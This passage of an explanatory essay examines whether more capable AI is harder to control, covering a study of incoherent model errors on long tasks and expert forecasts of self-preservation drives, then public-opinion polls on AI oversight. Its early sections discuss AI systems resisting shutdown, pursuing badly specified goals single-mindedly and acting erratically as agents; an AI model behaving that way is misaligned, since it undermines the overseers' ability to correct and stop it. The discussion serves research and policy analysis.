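They split a model's errors into two parts, using a standard formula from statistics:

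error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error and variance is the inconsistent part. Suppose the right answer to a sum is 10. A model that answers 14 every time has an average squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is correct, so all of the error is variance. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

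Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their errors were. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but still more incoherent.

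The results for intelligence were less clear. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more coherent on easy questions but stayed about as incoherent or became more so on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a mathematical target. Larger models got closer to the target, and a larger share of their remaining error was variance. The researchers conclude, as Sohl-Dickstein had in 2023, that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

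Critics objected to the word "incoherent". *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* argues that the technical definition has little to do with the everyday meaning. For example, if a larger model cuts bias² from 16 to 1 and variance from 4 to 3, its total error falls from 20 to 4, but variance's share rises from 20% to 75%. The larger model is more accurate and more consistent, yet it counts as more incoherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the experiments are also consistent with other conclusions. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. He and his colleagues revised their blog post, but he defended the main findings.

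The study provides little evidence on whether anyone could stop a model, since a model that answers a science question wrongly is not resisting control. The models are also from 2025 and well behind today's best. Most of the tasks had a clear goal, and Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers specify a goal badly, a very capable model will pursue it accurately, and bias will come to dominate after all.

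Even so, the finding about long tasks matters for control because companies increasingly use AI for such tasks. Averaging many attempts at a question reduces variance, but this doesn't work for actions an agent can't undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Erratic agents are also hard to supervise, since nobody knows in advance which attempt will go wrong.

### Which version of the belief holds up

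The evidence best supports a modest version of the slope claim, that people need better safeguards to keep the same degree of control over AI as it becomes more capable. The AISI results fit this version closely, because methods that work on current models are becoming somewhat less effective on newer ones. The improvements in instruction following also fit, because they came from deliberate work on training rather than from intelligence itself.

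However, none of these studies isolates the effect of intelligence. Newer models differ from older ones in capability, but also in how companies train them and how much of their reasoning they write down. A very capable model trained to write out all its reasoning might be easier to monitor than a weaker one that doesn't.

There is much less support for the idea that intelligence by itself makes machines want independence. Half of Field's experts expect drives for self-preservation to emerge, but that is a forecast. The calculation about shutdown suggests that it matters more whether a capable system pursues its task too single-mindedly. People who say that a smarter AI would be harder to override may therefore be right, even if they are wrong that it would resent the people who control it.

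It is still unclear whether smarter machines are harder to control overall, because that depends on whether safeguards improve as fast as the systems do. Expert estimates of the chance of catastrophe still range from zero to near certainty.

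## Does the belief lead people to support oversight of AI?

Most Americans want more oversight of AI, and people who think AI is more dangerous tend to want more oversight. It is much less clear whether they want it because they expect smarter machines to be harder to control. People worried about jobs, misuse or AI companies would give many of the same answers, and a lot of people support safety rules without being especially afraid of AI.

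### What Americans support

In late September 2026, AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 US adults from a probability-based panel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and the parties largely agreed on this. They differed more on speed, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying development was too fast.

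A Quinnipiac University poll the same month asked about more specific measures. It found that 86% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. When offered four options for the pace of development, 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News similarly summarised its own September poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

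Support is lower when a question includes a reasonable alternative. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 adults, conducted from 5 July to 1 August 2026 with quotas rather than a probability sample. It found that 59% wanted strict regulation of AI because of its potential risks, and 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation.

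Most people also think the government has done too little to regulate AI. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 68% held this view, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans, while 8% thought the government had done too much. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share who said the government was not doing enough rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

Some of the most quoted figures come from campaigners. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults, in which 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI at all, or at least not until it is proven safe and controllable, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. The institute published these results three days before its statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence,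 which used very similar wording. It also chose the descriptions of advanced AI that people read before answering, and few people would say a company should release something before it is safe. The results could still be accurate, and they are in line with those of independent pollsters.

### How wording changes the answers

In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, 71% supported regulation that slows AI, but 37% agreed with a statement opposing it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average ratings behind these percentages were 4.90 for the supportive statement and 3.40 for the opposing one, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

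If people had answered consistently, the opposing statement would have averaged 8 − 4.90 = 3.10, which is 0.3 points below its actual average. Reversing that statement's score and averaging the two gives 4.75, still above the midpoint of 4. Agreement bias probably inflates the measured support, but it doesn't seem to account for all of it.

The discrepancy was bigger on a question about speed. Sentience Institute found that only 49% thought AI development was too fast, while 30% thought the pace was fine and 19% were uncertain. Taken at face value, these answers mean that at least 22% of respondents supported regulation to slow AI down without thinking it was going too fast. Some may have had good reasons, but many were probably just agreeing with a proposal that sounded sensible.

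The survey also asked about several bans and other limits:

| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Public campaigns to slow AI development | 71% |
| A six-month pause on AI development | 69% |
| A ban on artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans | 63% |
| A global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans | 64% |
| A global ban on sentience in robots and AIs | 70% |
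| A global ban on AI-enhanced humans | 71% |
| A global ban on robot-human hybrids | 72% |

The two proposals that mention AI smarter than humans had the least support. They should have been among the most popular if people mainly wanted bans because they thought smarter machines were harder to control. People may have been reluctant to give up the benefits of very intelligent AI, whereas most of them would lose nothing from a ban on robot-human hybrids. Even so, the pattern looks more like a general dislike of strange new technology than a specific worry about intelligence.

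Wording has less effect on the answers to some questions. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll that offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it. In that poll, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. The share was almost the same in the AP-NORC poll seven months later, in which nearly everyone called the pace too fast, about right or too slow. The people who chose "not sure" in the Pew poll seem to be mostly people who would otherwise have said about right or too slow.

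### People who see more risk want more rules

Bullock and colleagues studied who supports AI regulation, using 1,099 US adults' answers to the AIMS survey. Respondents took it online between May and July 2023, and the sample matched the census on age, gender, education, income, race and region.

The researchers measured perceived risk by averaging agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that robots or AIs may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. They calculated separate scores for slowing AI development and banning advanced AI, each by averaging agreement with three statements.

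They then estimated two regressions together, one for each policy score. A coefficient of 0.5 means that people one standard deviation higher on a predictor are half a standard deviation higher in support than people who match them on the model's other variables. The full model also included age, gender, income, education, race, political views and contact with AI.

| | Slowing AI: simple correlation | Slowing AI: coefficient | Bans: simple correlation | Bans: coefficient |
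|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | −0.05 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.14 | −0.26 | 0.05 |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.46 | −0.18 | −0.38 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk was by far the best predictor of support. On the original seven-point scales, people who rated the risk one point higher were about 0.5 points more supportive of slowing AI and 0.6 points more supportive of bans. Adding perceived risk to the model raised the share of variation it explained from at most 28% to 46%.

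Among people with the same trust in AI companies and in AI itself, those who trusted the government more were somewhat more in favour of regulation. Without accounting for those other kinds of trust, trust in government seems unrelated to support for regulation. This is because people who trusted the government also tended to trust AI companies and AI, and that trust was associated with less support for restrictions.

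These results don't show that fear of losing control leads people to support regulation. None of the four risk statements mentions control, and three don't specify a cause of the harm. A person who expects AI to take their job and fill the internet with scams could agree with all three. Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content, probably also inflates the correlation with bans, because all four risk statements describe a danger and all three ban statements support a ban. Bullock and colleagues checked whether a single factor dominated the answers. The 37% of variation that one factor accounted for is below the usual threshold of 50%, but they say this test isn't definitive.

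The survey asked whether people trust an AI's creators to be able to control all current and future versions of it, but the researchers made this question part of their measure of trust in companies. "No" counted as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7. The paper gives the average as 4.84, but this must be a mistake, because it doesn't fit the average for the whole trust measure. The other published figures imply an average of about 3.4, which means people who answered "no" outnumbered those who answered "yes" by about 20 percentage points.

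This question is much closer to the everyday belief than anything in the risk score. The AIMS data are public, so anyone could test how well answers to this question alone predict support for regulation.

### The same pattern in seven countries

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked how strongly people agreed that AI requires regulation. Agreement was high in all seven countries, and the averages were highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States.

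They then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Each person compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether they put governments or companies in charge, and whether they were national or international.

Proposals that aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that aimed at innovation. This preference is fairly moderate. If both aims came up equally often, people chose the safety proposals about 56% of the time and the innovation proposals about 44%. The preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. The safety result is good evidence because people had to choose between proposals, so agreement bias couldn't affect it.

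People preferred safety more strongly if they saw AI as riskier, its effects on society as less predictable, or its effects on themselves as greater. In a separate regression that allowed for differences between countries, people who perceived more risk or knew more about AI agreed more strongly that AI requires regulation. Political ideology, trust in technology firms and trust in government made no clear difference. Bullock and colleagues found that trust mattered, perhaps because they asked about slowing and banning AI rather than whether it needs any regulation.

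Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the proposals but not how dangerous people thought AI was, so they can show that a focus on safety makes a proposal more popular, but not that fear of AI is the reason. The preference for safety was also about as strong for AI in the workplace as for AI in policing or warfare. If people mainly feared losing control of AI, they would probably have cared most about safety in warfare, where a machine that nobody could stop would do the most damage.

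### Other reasons to want regulation

Concern about jobs may well matter as much as concern about control. Fortune reports that people in the AP-NORC poll were about as likely to call protecting workers highly important as keeping AI under human control. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes research in which voters had to choose between two worries and leaned towards economic disruption over AI falling out of human control. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) reports that people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely to want to restrict it.

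In a 2024 experiment cited by Bullock and colleagues, Heinrich and Witko found that describing AI as a replacement for workers increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology.

Concern about misuse may well be another reason people support oversight. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents than about people using AI to do harm. Since 86% supported independent safety standards, at least 53% supported them without choosing autonomous agents as the greater concern.

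Many people also distrust the industry. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. People who don't believe a company's safety claims have an obvious reason to want independent checks, whether or not they think AI could escape control.

Distrust of companies could be part of the reason that support for regulation is so high in general, even though Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in technology firms made no clear difference to people's support. A reason that nearly everyone shares can't explain why some people want more regulation than others. Perceived risk explains more of those differences. Worries about losing jobs could also raise support in general, since Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear differences between occupations and suggest that these worries are widespread.

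Some people also want rules just because AI is new and powerful. In the Annenberg survey, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but only 39% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country. So at least 29% wanted more regulation without expecting a negative impact. In the Quinnipiac poll, at least two-fifths of people who weren't concerned about AI threatening human survival still supported independent safety standards. People can support precautions against harm they don't expect, as most supporters of food inspections do.

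People want humans involved even where there is no question of AI escaping control. In March, Quinnipiac University pollsters asked who people would rely on to read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than a human. 3% would rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted both. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without supervision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole, and between 45% and 54% didn't want AI involved in those decisions at all. A program that assesses loans can be fairly simple and fully controllable, so some of the 8 in 10 who want AI "under human control" may just mean that a person should make the important decisions.

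### Why it isn't clear what causes the support

Bullock and colleagues found a strong correlation between perceived risk and support for bans. In the Corion experiments, however, reading about an autonomous assistant made people see AI as more harmful but did not detectably change their support for bans. Both results can be right, because the correlation reflects views formed over years, while the experiments tested the effect of a few minutes of reading.

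The Corion experiments were also too small to settle the question. Even if the whole coefficient of 0.59 for bans is causal, a text that raises perceived risk by 0.2 standard deviations should raise support for bans by only about 0.12 standard deviations. An experiment with two equal groups would need around 2,250 people to have an 80% chance of detecting this, and about 36,000 if only a quarter of the coefficient is causal. The largest Corion experiment had 1,451 people. These experiments would therefore probably have missed an effect of fear of AI on policy views, whether it was large or small.

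The causation could also run in the other direction, since people who already want to restrict technology companies have a reason to describe their products as dangerous. Or general unease could make people more likely both to hold the belief and to support oversight.

In one experiment by Złotowski and colleagues, learning that robots could disregard commands increased opposition to robotics research. This is the best evidence that fear of losing control can affect what people want governments and scientists to do. However, the study was about robots in 2017, and opposing research is different from supporting safety rules.

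In the Rutgers survey, the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% by August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Yet 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, a gap of 5 points, compared with 12 for confidence. If confidence had a large effect on support for regulation, the parties would probably be further apart. But they might be close together for different reasons, such as concern about companies in one party and about children in the other.

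To test the effect of the belief itself, researchers would give randomly chosen groups different evidence about whether AI gets harder to control as it becomes more intelligent. They would then check that people's views about control had changed, and ask whether they support a rule that clearly addresses control, such as compulsory tests of whether operators can shut a system down. The description of the rule would need to leave out jobs, criminals and company profits. No published study appears to have done this.

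### Competition with China and the other things voters care about

Poll questions about slowing down AI rarely mention everything that people might have to give up. The Quinnipiac question about safety standards is better than most because it mentions a delay, but it omits President Trump's objection to a slowdown, which is that China might gain an advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults called competing with China highly important, compared with about 8 in 10 for human control. Those who care about competing with China are disproportionately Republican.

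In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. By late September the gap in the AP-NORC poll was 22 points, mostly because fewer Republicans held that view. Republicans may have been following Trump, although the two polls used different samples and wording.

International agreements would reduce the fear of falling behind, but they are less popular in the United States and China, the countries that matter most. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules to national ones. Americans had no clear preference, and people in China preferred national rules. The preference for safety over innovation was also weakest in China, where it was too small to rule out chance.

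There is little direct evidence about whether AI changes how people vote. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 40% of registered voters found it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and 37% found it very urgent. But people can call many issues urgent without voting on them. To find out whether AI could decide their vote, a pollster would have to ask them to rank it against prices, healthcare and immigration.

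Voters who care about AI have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Someone who wants strict regulation but expects both parties to do a bad job has little reason to choose between them on this issue.

People seem to become more politically active about AI when it affects where they live. The share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61% between the two Annenberg surveys of 2026, which were about four months apart. Over the same period, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, which could easily be chance. Fortune notes that data centres have been a prominent issue in major political races. Their opponents may worry about electricity bills or the environment, so politicians who respond to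 them won't necessarily do anything about controlling AI.

### Can the belief make people give up?

Believing that AI is getting harder to control might lead people to support stronger safeguards, or to see no point in them if they think control is hopeless. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press for its report on the AP-NORC poll, brought up *The Terminator* and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

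Many people doubt that anyone will act. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that about two-thirds of Americans don't expect government policy to ensure appropriate use. In the Future of Life Institute poll, around half expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards.

So far, these doubts don't seem to have stopped people from wanting rules. Since 73% of people in the Future of Life Institute poll supported slow and heavily regulated development, at least a fifth must have wanted it while expecting the opposite. Future of Life Institute (2025) also reports that people want strong safeguards even though they see the development of advanced AI as inevitable. But supporting a rule in a survey takes little effort. Resignation would be more likely to affect whether people write to a politician, go to a meeting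 or change their vote, which these polls didn't measure.

Some evidence suggests that hopelessness could reduce support for oversight. Two of the three questions that Bullock and colleagues used to measure trust in government were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so the small positive coefficients for that trust may mean that people support rules more when they think rules can work. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, people who read about the dangers of AI became less confident that testing can make it safe, which could undermine efforts to build support for testing through such warnings.

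The communication researcher Kim Witte, writing about health warnings in 1992, argued that frightening messages lead people to act if they believe they can do something effective, and otherwise to avoid the subject. If the same is true of AI, warnings that smarter systems will need better safeguards should increase support for oversight, while warnings that nobody could ever control such systems might not.

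The second kind of warning could also change which policies people want. If no safeguard can work on a superintelligent machine, safety tests are useless, but a ban on building one makes sense. In a Quinnipiac poll, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI, but only until someone can evaluate the systems' safety. Most of them therefore probably don't believe that safeguards are impossible, though some may.

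### Should policymakers rely on these polls?

The best argument for relying on these polls is their consistency. Different pollsters, some using probability samples, have found majorities for stronger oversight with many question wordings. These majorities usually include both parties, and support remains high when the question mentions slower development. The choice experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg avoids the agreement bias that affects many of the polls and still finds a preference for safety.

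Policymakers also don't need to know whether the everyday belief that smarter machines are harder to control is correct, or whether it is the reason for the support. Independent safety tests could help with misuse and dishonest companies as well as machines that don't follow instructions, so people can support the tests for different reasons.

The support doesn't appear to depend on ignorance of AI either. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI supported regulation more. In the Annenberg survey, 63% of the heaviest AI users thought the government had done too little, compared with 71% of those who didn't use AI.

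Even people who use AI every day know little about how it works. Rutgers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and they got 48% right on average, about the same as guessing. Daily users got 49% right, though 82% of them said they understood the basics. This is a good reason not to use polls to settle technical questions, such as how capable a system should be before it needs a licence or what a shutdown test should involve.

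People are also much less sure who should be in charge. In the Annenberg survey of February and March, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulation, 15% preferred state governments and 33% were unsure. A Fox News poll found that men and older voters preferred Congress to take control of AI development, while women and younger voters thought the technology industry should monitor its own creations. This is odd if most people distrust the leaders of AI companies, and suggests that many voters haven't thought much about what oversight would involve.

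The polls are better evidence that the public would accept some binding safety rule than that it supports any particular one. Quinnipiac asked only about independent safety standards, so politicians who used its 86% to justify the waiting period Amodei has proposed would be guessing that the public supports it.
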